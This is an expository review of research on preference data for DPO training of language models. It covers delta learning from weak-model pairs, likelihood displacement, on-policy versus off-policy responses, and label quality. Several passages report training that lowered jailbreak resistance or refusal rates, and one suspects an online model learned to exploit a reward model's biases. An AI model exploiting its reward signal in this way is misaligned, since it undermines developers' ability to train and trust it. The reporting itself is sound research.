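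| Preference data | Score of the chosen responses' generator | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 22 generators | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average in the best of the small-model datasets and 4.44 in the Tülu 3 data. Training on the small-model dataset nevertheless worked as well. Its lead of 0.4 points, averaged over 11 benchmarks, means little because Geng and colleagues tuned the training settings for each dataset and kept the best of five random seeds for their top setup, following the practice of Tülu 3's developers.

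The recipe also raised the score of a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data. Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 62.4 with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model.

The "weak" chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which has nearly the same average score as Tülu-3-8B-SFT but different strengths. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2. Training raised Tülu to 42.6, still far below Qwen, so on this benchmark the chosen responses may have been better than Tülu's own. On IFEval, Tülu started at 71.3, above Qwen's 64.0, and training on Qwen's responses raised it to 78.6. The trained model scored higher than both the starting model and Qwen, as the hypothesis predicts.

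The clearest case is school mathematics with the Llama pair. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, just below Tülu-3-8B-SFT at 76.0. In a talk on this work in *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that SFT lowered Tülu's score to 70.3 with the 3B model's responses and to 46.4 with the 1B model's. DPO with the 3B responses preferred over the 1B responses raised it to 81.5.

A larger model is better on average but worse in some respects, and labelling preferences by model size passes on those weaknesses too. Tülu's average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's. Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1 on the same tests. Geng and colleagues suggest that the difference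 between the two models lowered Tülu's resistance. The prompts probably contributed, because training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1.

### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues next looked at the size of the gap. The Qwen 2.5 family has seven models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. For each pairing, they built a dataset using the same 100,000 prompts and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

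Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although its developers built it quite differently. Both that dataset and Qwen 3B over 1.5B have gaps above 0.55, which would explain why their results were so similar.

Only the pairing of 1.5B over 0.5B did worse than expected from its gap, and it was the only one whose chosen responses came from a model much weaker than Tülu. So the quality of the chosen responses does matter at the bottom of the range. To see how far up the range it matters, the team compared DPO on the best dataset for each generator of chosen responses with SFT on that generator's responses. SFT helped only when the generator was stronger than Tülu, and stronger generators helped more. The gains from DPO grew quickly until the generator was about as good as Tülu, and very little after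 that. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model, though this comparison is a little unfair to SFT because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on strong responses and may have had little left to gain from more.

Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. These pairs contained some of the best responses in the experiment. Training on the same chosen responses did not make the model worse when an even weaker model wrote the rejected ones. If DPO worked mainly by imitating the chosen responses, the choice of rejected responses should not have determined whether the model improved or got worse.

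### When both responses become less likely

During the two harmful runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, which the DPO loss permits. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. Since probabilities sum to one, some other responses must become more probable. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

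Both kinds occurred in experiments with one prompt and single-token answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place, so the meaning of the answer barely changed. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

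This can happen because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and the model computes another vector, the hidden embedding, for the text so far. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the chosen token is "No", with vector (2, 1), and the rejected token is "Never", with vector (3, 0). A third token, "Yes", has vector (−2, 1). The first number represents how negative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and adding this to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained on "Never", which lowers the loss. But the step also moved the hidden embedding away from negative words in general, so "Yes" gained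 the most.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the same analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. The higher the score, the more similar the responses are to the model, and the more the chosen one tends to lose probability. In a test on safety data, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and did so better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

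The same explanation may apply to the harmful Qwen datasets, since a 72B and a 32B model from one family may well write similar answers. As a second explanation, Geng and colleagues conjecture that if both responses are much better than anything the student writes, lowering the probability of both suppresses good behaviour. This doesn't account for every result, because both models in the 32B-over-14B pairing are also far stronger than Tülu, and that dataset did not push the model below its starting score. CHES also measures how similar two responses look to the model, not how close they are in quality, and two equally good answers can have hardly a word in common.

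### A proof that two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that their idea works in a much simpler system, logistic regression. Here a model is just a vector $\theta$ that sorts inputs into two classes according to the sign of $\langle \theta, x \rangle$. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and a perfect vector $\theta^*$ defines the right answers. A model's accuracy depends only on its alignment $\alpha$ with $\theta^*$, the cosine of the angle between them:

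$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

There is a student with alignment $\alpha_0$ and two teachers with alignments $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. For each input, the better teacher's answer counts as chosen and the worse teacher's as rejected, even when the worse teacher happens to be right. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, without the weight $\sigma(-m)$ that DPO applies. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student in the direction

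$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

which is toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Now split each model's unit vector into a part along $\theta^*$ and a remainder $e$ at right angles to it, which represents the model's errors. The first steps of training improve the student exactly when

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

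The first term is the useful signal. If a student has alignment 0.8 and its teachers have 0.5 and 0.3 (accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%), the signal is 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072. It is positive although both teachers are clearly worse than the student. The teachers affect it only through the difference in their alignments, so teachers with alignments of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same signal.

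The second term is noise. It is harmful when the better teacher's errors are more similar to the student's than the worse teacher's errors are, because moving toward the better teacher then reinforces the student's mistakes. In the example, training helps as long as the inner product is below 0.072 / 0.8 = 0.09.

This is likely in high dimensions because random directions there are almost at right angles. If the three sets of errors are unrelated, the inner product in the example is typically around 0.08 in 100 dimensions, which is close to the limit, but only around 0.008 in 10,000 dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that in more than 2,000 dimensions, with a student at 80% accuracy and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs will improve the student.

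Real language models make related errors because they learn from much the same text. Errors that the two teachers share cancel in $e_c - e_r$, so two teachers from the same model family could leave less error in the difference than two unrelated teachers. Errors that only the student and the better teacher share are a problem, but the theorem assumes random teachers, so it doesn't show how common those errors are in practice.

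The guarantee also holds only if training stops in time. As training continues, the student's direction gets closer to that of $v$. With unrelated errors, $v$ in the example has an alignment of about 0.15, or 55% accuracy, which is worse than either teacher. The model that turned every word into a heading may have gone too far in a similar way. But the proof doesn't reproduce the levelling-off at 0.55, because in logistic regression a larger gap keeps giving a larger expected improvement.

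### Olmo 3 and the missing contrast

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes what happened when developers used these ideas in a full training pipeline. Some of Geng's team belong to the same institute, so this is not an independent replication. But the developers first tried the more conventional plan of modernising the data, and changed course when it failed.

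They started with the preference data from the previous model, OLMo 2, which came from a pipeline like UltraFeedback's. They replaced the models that generated the responses with newer, stronger ones, and the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1, but the average score didn't improve. They suspected that almost all the generators were now so good that the chosen and rejected responses barely differed. So they made sure the judge always saw some responses from weak models, and used the lowest-scored response, instead of a random one, as the rejected response. They also built pairs based on model size, with a response from Qwen3 32B chosen over one from Qwen3 0.6B, and finally combined the two kinds of pairs. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's average over nine benchmarks and four of its individual scores. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks.

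| Preference data | Average | BBH | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer generators and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| + responses from weak models | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| + lowest-scored response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
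| Size-based pairs only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Size-based and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Making the rejected responses worse added 2.0 points to the average, which is good evidence that contrast matters. The better generators may also have helped. They raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.3 points, but losses on BBH, IFEval and a few other tests cancelled out that gain in the average. The extra contrast then did not raise the AlpacaEval score, which went from 47.5 to 47.0. This agrees with Pan and colleagues, who also found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most on AlpacaEval.

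Size-based pairs were better for mathematics, judged pairs were better for following instructions, and combining the two beat using either alone. The developers conclude that the two kinds of pairs provide complementary signals. However, much of the combination's advantage comes from one benchmark, BBH. Without it, the combination's lead over the size-based pairs falls from 2.8 points to 1.0.

The developers used only size-based pairs for the version of the model that reasons at length before it answers, because few open models of that kind were available to generate responses. Further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B lowered a development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on all ten benchmarks. DPO with the same responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. This only partly fits the first condition of the hypothesis, because imitation did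 hurt, but the student remained far below Qwen3 32B, which scores 83.2 on these benchmarks. The result does show that a pair can be useful for DPO even when its chosen response is useless for SFT.

The advantage remained after the next stage of training, which was 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically scored answers. The model first trained with DPO scored 74.1, and the model trained without DPO scored 71.9, in one run each.

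As in the proof, more training did not always help. With size-based pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The *Olmo 3* developers therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune. Geng and Lambert report that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, came to build pairs in a similar way.

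### Tests by other groups

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 16,500 mathematics problems. SFT on solutions from a weak 7B model made Nemotron worse. DPO with those same solutions as the preferred responses and a 3B model's solutions as the rejected ones improved it about as much as DPO on solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, labeled using the correct answers.

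They then kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected responses and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores in science and coding, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. Lee and colleagues attribute this rise to the growing gap between the chosen and rejected responses. But because the rejected responses always came from the same model, the chosen responses improved as much as the gap grew. The result therefore also fits Pan and colleagues' view.

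Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B using several pairs of smaller, weaker models. The best single pair raised Qwen3-8B's average score on reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. On questions that required searching for information, the best single pair added 3.0 points, whereas SFT on the chosen responses from one pair made the model worse.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the gains from different model pairs add up. Training on all the datasets mixed together did worse than training on the best one alone, and training on them one after another left the model below its starting point. Training a separate small set of added weights on each pair's data and then merging the sets worked, raising the gains to 6.8 points for reasoning and 7.3 for search. Two models' outputs seem to contain only part of what a student model could learn.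 *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that data from a single pair of generators trained worse models than data from several.

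## The view that the responses should come from the model being trained

Chosen quality and the quality gap describe how good the responses are, regardless of their source. Some researchers think the source matters too, and that a model learns most from comparisons between its own responses.

DPO mainly affects responses that resemble those in the data. Pan and colleagues used this limit to argue for improving the chosen responses, but it also applies to mistakes. If a model tends to invent citations and no response in the data contains an invented citation, training does little to correct that tendency.

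The DPO loss also treats common and rare mistakes alike, because it depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. If training makes a mistake ten times rarer, the log-probability ratio falls by about 2.3 whether the model used to make the mistake in half its answers or in one in a million, and the loss improves equally in both cases. Users would notice the change only if the mistake had been common. When other models write the rejected responses, a lot of training can go into suppressing mistakes that the model never makes. Having the model write them itself keeps each mistake about as common in the data as in its answers.

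The same reasoning suggests that a model's own responses are less useful for kinds of problems it almost never solves, because it will rarely produce a good solution to use as the chosen response.

### Mode-seeking training

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that differ in whether they keep sampling new responses from the model and whether they push down the probability of bad responses. Both features helped, and the paper explained this with the idea of "mode-seeking" training.

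The idea rests on two ways of measuring how far a model $\pi_\theta$ is from an ideal model $\pi^*$:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_y \pi^*(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The forward divergence is large when the model rarely gives responses that the ideal model would often give. Minimising it spreads probability over all the good responses (the modes), which is called "mode-covering". The reverse divergence is large when the model often gives responses that the ideal model would rarely give. It can be fairly small even if the model gives only one of the good responses.

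Suppose A and B are good answers, C is a bad one, and the ideal model gives them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% of the time.

| Model | A | B | C | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Settles on A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The model that answers badly 40% of the time is closer to the ideal by the forward measure. Minimising either measure would lead to the ideal model with unlimited data and training, so the difference matters only because real data and training are far more limited.

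Tajwar and colleagues prove that SFT on a fixed set of selected responses minimises a forward divergence, while methods that sample from the current model, such as reinforcement learning with a reward model, minimise a version of the reverse divergence. DPO on fixed data does neither exactly, but its behaviour is mode-seeking. When it lowers the probability of a rejected response, most of that probability moves to responses that were already likely under the model.

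Their first experiments used a toy problem in which a model writes sequences of ten tokens and the reward for each sequence is known. They kept the total number of samples fixed and varied how often they drew new ones from the current version of the model. The model learned faster when they drew new samples more often. Old samples did the most harm when the starting model rarely wrote the best sequences.

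They found the same pattern when they trained language models to write responses of a particular length. Fresh samples clearly helped when the shortest response was best, which required a large change in behaviour, but made little difference when the best length was the average in the data. In a test with simulated human preferences, the small model Pythia-1.4B also received higher rewards with fresher samples.

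The team then combined the two features. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs. In the length experiments, when the best length was far from the usual one, this method beat both PPO and DPO on fixed data.

These experiments are from early 2024, and most of the models are small. The "off-policy" data in the sampling experiments were mostly older responses from the same model. The results are good evidence that a model's current mistakes are more useful than its past ones, but they don't show whether its own responses are more useful than a stronger model's.

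### What explains the advantage of online training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines why online training, in which the model writes new responses throughout, tends to beat offline training on a fixed dataset. The experiments used small T5 models and four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations.

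An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the ground truth. It labelled the offline data and judged the trained models. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from those labels and then labelled the new responses. Both kinds of training used IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

Online training generally gave better results than offline training for the same amount of drift from the SFT model, and its best results were also better, even though its labels were less accurate. The offline labels were correct by definition, because the model that produced them also judged the results. The online labels came from an imperfect copy of that model, which was right on roughly 70 to 90% of its training pairs and became less accurate as the language model changed. In this setting, using responses from the current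 model seems to have mattered more than having perfect labels.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. One was coverage, the idea that online training might do better simply because it produces more varied responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new model on the same pairs in random order. The new model did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way, except on the chatbot conversations, where it came close to online training. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm, so the responses apparently need to come from a recent version of the model but not from the exact current one.

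Another possible explanation was that the fixed dataset contained worse responses. To test this, the team generated both responses in each pair with the finished online model, which wrote much better ones. Offline training on those pairs produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model. This is some evidence against the view that the quality of the chosen responses decides the result, though two responses from one strong model may also have been too similar to learn from.

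They partly checked this by pairing responses from the online model after 800 training steps with responses from the same model after 4,000 steps. The wider contrast didn't help, but pairing the 800-step model's responses with the SFT model's own did. The original dataset was also hard to beat. The SFT model had trained on all the responses in that dataset, so they probably resembled what the model would write itself.

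The loss function did not fully explain the gap either. When the team replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, online training kept its advantage except on the chatbot conversations. But with imitation, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain the gap for imitation but not for training on comparisons. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it.

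The online models wrote better responses than the offline models, but better classification didn't explain the difference. The offline models learned to pick the better response in 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while the online models did no better than chance.

The remaining explanation was the responses' closeness to the starting model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments behind it changed the responses' quality and contrast along with which model wrote them. The experiments also didn't use the strongest models of the time. But the shuffling experiment kept every response and label the same, so it provides some of the cleanest evidence that a pair's usefulness depends on which model is trained on it.

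### Mixing on-policy and off-policy responses

Few developers have to choose between purely on-policy and purely off-policy data. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared three datasets with the same prompts. In the first, other models wrote both responses in every pair. In the second, the SFT model being trained wrote one response and another model wrote the other. The third was a mixture with an equal number of responses from each model. Including on-policy data gave a better average score than using only other models' responses. Of the 271,409 pairs in the final recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, 19,444 (about 7%) came from the on-policy set.

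Pan and colleagues tested small amounts of on-policy data more closely. They had Tülu-3-8B-SFT write new rejected responses and mixed these into datasets whose chosen responses were of high or low quality.

| Mean score of chosen | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
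| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Including 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good, but by only 1.9 when they were poor. The 1.9 may be an overestimate, because the baseline of 25.8 matches the earlier result for low-tier chosen responses, while −4.18 is the mean score of the medium tier. Compared with the medium tier's 26.7, the gain is 1.0.

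Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data can amplify the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones. Their result also complicates their claim that rejected responses matter little. Replacing a small share of the rejected responses with the model's own changed the AlpacaEval score by 4.9 points, while going from the best to the worst available rejected responses in their main experiments on UltraFeedback changed it by only 2.9. The source of the rejected responses may therefore matter more than their quality, at least on this benchmark. The benefit did not extend to TruthfulQA, where scores fell by about 2 points.

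More on-policy data is not always better. He and colleagues' failed experiment used only on-policy rejected responses and only off-policy chosen ones. They also tried the reverse, with the model's own high-scoring responses as chosen and other models' low-scoring responses as rejected. This too did much worse than letting either source supply the chosen response, although half of the responses were on-policy in all three datasets. In both one-sided datasets, a response's source revealed whether it was chosen or rejected. Source is a much weaker clue when only 10 or 20% of the data is on-policy, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

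*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that purely on-policy and purely off-policy DPO scored within a point of each other overall on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and that a balanced mixture beat both. Across its experiments, mixing added an average of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval 2 over using one source alone. On-policy data worked better for mathematics and coding, and off-policy data for creative writing and personal recommendations. This may be because a model's own attempts at a mathematics problem include both right and wrong answers, while a wider range of authors offers more styles and ideas for a story.

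### Authorship or quality

On-policy and off-policy data usually differ in more than the source of the responses. *3D-Properties* (2024) reported that off-policy data made DPO less effective on competition mathematics. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained wrote eight solutions to each problem. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's reference solutions, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older model with limited ability. The two sets of pairs therefore differed in style and quality as well as source.

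Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, make the stronger claim that authorship, not data quality, explains the difference. They trained two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, each on its own responses to 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. Each model wrote 64 responses per prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one. The rejected one was the response closest to two standard deviations below the mean score, following a recipe that Xiao and colleagues had found to work well in English.

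They then repeated the procedure for EuroLLM-9B with responses written by aya-3B. The largest gain was 1.7 points. The table shows how EuroLLM's average scores changed when it was trained on all seven languages together.

| Language | Before training | DPO on its own responses | DPO on aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | 47.4 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | 56.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
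| Spanish | 51.8 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | 52.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The contrast in these runs is small, although Zhang and colleagues call it sharp. The average gain is 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 with aya's, and aya's responses gave the better result in two of the seven languages. The contrast is larger when the model trains on one language at a time, mostly because of Italian, where EuroLLM gained 3.6 points from its own responses and lost 0.5 with aya's.

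The experiment also can't separate the effect of which model wrote the responses from the effect of their quality. Aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B and scored lower in every language before training. Zhang and colleagues also sampled Aya's responses at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. Temperature controls how much a model's responses vary, so Aya's 64 responses were probably more alike, with a weaker best response and a smaller gap. Any of these differences could have reduced the gain. Training Aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses would be a better test, because the off-policy responses would then come from the stronger model.

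SFT on EuroLLM's own highest-scoring responses left its average across the seven languages roughly unchanged, while SFT on aya's lowered it by 6.8 points. DPO seems to have been much less sensitive to responses from a weaker model, which fits the argument by Geng and colleagues that the difference between two weak responses can still be useful.

### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether the responses should come from the model being trained depends on the model. They compared UltraFeedback's responses with the trained model's own, and labeled both with the preference model PairRM. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after one round of DPO. The preferred responses column gives the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the model's own response to one from UltraFeedback.

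| Model | Own responses preferred | Before training | Off-policy DPO | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (after SFT) | 40% | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. The three weakest models scored lower after training on their own responses.

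Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model hasn't yet learned what a good response looks like, and it benefits from varied responses by other models. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses and benefits more from high-quality ones, including its own.

Their test for the stage takes two responses from the model and two from the off-policy dataset for each prompt, and a preference model compares each of the model's responses with each of the off-policy ones. If the model's responses win more than half of all comparisons, the model is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own responses. The stage therefore depends on the alternative data as well as the model. A model could be ready for on-policy training if the alternative is UltraFeedback but not if a much stronger model wrote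 the alternative responses.

Zephyr changed stage during training. After a round on UltraFeedback, its own responses won 66% of the comparisons. A second round on its own responses raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3, while a second round on UltraFeedback raised it only to 23.8. When both rounds used its own responses, it scored just 19.2.

The test failed once. After a round of on-policy training, Zephyr's responses won 58% of the comparisons, but a second round on UltraFeedback added 8.5 points, while a second on-policy round added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of the time in a separate, length-controlled comparison. The test's result can therefore depend on the judge.

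The test compares the quality of responses, but the account probably doesn't reduce to using whichever source writes better ones. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. At the start, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

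Response quality alone doesn't explain the early results. Sun and colleagues credit UltraFeedback's variety, but its pairs also come from models of very different ability, and a wider quality gap would explain the same pattern. In the later round, training on Zephyr's own responses worked better than training on Llama's, which supports the case for on-policy data. Without length control, though, the two resulting models had almost identical win rates, 36.9% and 37.0%.

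These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found that on-policy sampling helps most when the model rarely writes good responses. But they sampled repeatedly as the model improved, so it could move toward good responses in small steps, while Sun and colleagues generated new responses only once per round. Sun and colleagues also compared on-policy responses with those of other, often stronger models, while Tajwar and colleagues mostly compared them with older samples from the same model. A weak model may be able to improve through its own responses, but a single batch of them helps much less than better examples would.

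### Small gaps and uncertain labels

Two responses from one model are usually closer in quality than responses from a strong and a weak model, so judges will probably label on-policy pairs less accurately. If so, the additional label errors might outweigh the advantages of training the model on its own mistakes.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by sampling more responses. Suppose the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. Two random responses then differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of five by about 2.3. With 64 responses and Zhang and colleagues' selection rule, the two selected responses differ by about 4.3 on average. If half of the variance in the scores is random error, the labels are right for 75% of random pairs and more than 99% of pairs that differ by 4.3 standard deviations.

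The wide gaps between the best and worst of five responses in Huang and Goyal's pairs fit this reasoning. Tang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the objection is not decisive, because online training outperformed offline training despite less accurate labels, and widening the contrast alone did not help offline training.

However, sampling many responses takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues had to generate and score 1.28 million responses for each language. The calculation above also assumes that scoring errors are random. If a reward model consistently overrates long responses, selecting the highest-scoring of 64 will favour length as well as quality, and sampling more responses makes this worse.

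Repeated on-policy training can compound such a bias. Zhang and colleagues tried an online version of their method on Danish, with 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. Its scores stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's. The offline version, which also used the model's own responses but generated them in advance, gained about 0.6 points. They suspect that the online model was learning to exploit the reward model's biases. The test covered only one language and used fewer responses per prompt, so it is weak evidence against online training in general.

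Sampling more responses also doesn't help when all of the model's responses to a prompt fail in the same way. The reward model will still rank them, but the ranking may reflect only differences in wording. A correct answer has to come from another model or a person.

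## The view that correct labels matter more than good responses

A wrong label makes DPO push the model toward the worse response, however good both responses are. Ivison and colleagues make the stronger claim that choosing the right response from a pair matters more than how good the responses are. They base this on a comparison of existing datasets and an experiment with parts of UltraFeedback.

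### Fourteen datasets

They started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had been through SFT, and trained it with DPO on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. The table shows the average benchmark score for nine of them.

| Preference data | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
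| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | language model | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | people | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | votes on a website | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | people | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | votes by volunteers | 34,269 | 51.5 |

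The two versions of UltraFeedback are the closest thing to a test of the labels, because they draw on the same pool of responses. One version uses GPT-4's overall score to select the chosen and rejected responses, and the other uses the average of its aspect scores. The model trained on the aspect-score version scored 0.7 points higher overall, with gains of about 2 points each in reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. Better labels could explain this, but so could differences in the responses, since the two versions don't contain the same pairs.

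The other datasets differ in almost every respect, not just their labels. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs trained about as good a model as 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ivison and colleagues credit HelpSteer's aspect scores, but its prompts and the models that generated its responses were also different. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4's labels did better than human labels, but there were twice as many GPT-4-labeled pairs.

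Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers who voted tended to prefer toxic answers. If so, labels that reflected the wrong preferences made the model much less safe. But the site's users may also have written unusual prompts, so the labels may not fully explain the drop.

### Strong, middle and weak generators

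In the second experiment, Ivison and colleagues sorted the 17 models that generated UltraFeedback's responses into three groups by their average score from GPT-4. The strong group consisted of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, WizardLM-70B and Bard. The weak group included Alpaca-7B, Pythia-12B and Falcon-40B-Instruct. For each group, they took 10,000 prompts, kept only the responses by that group's models, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random lower-scoring one.

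| Training data | Average | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| Strong generators, 10,000 pairs | 57.3 | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Middle generators, 10,000 pairs | 58.1 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
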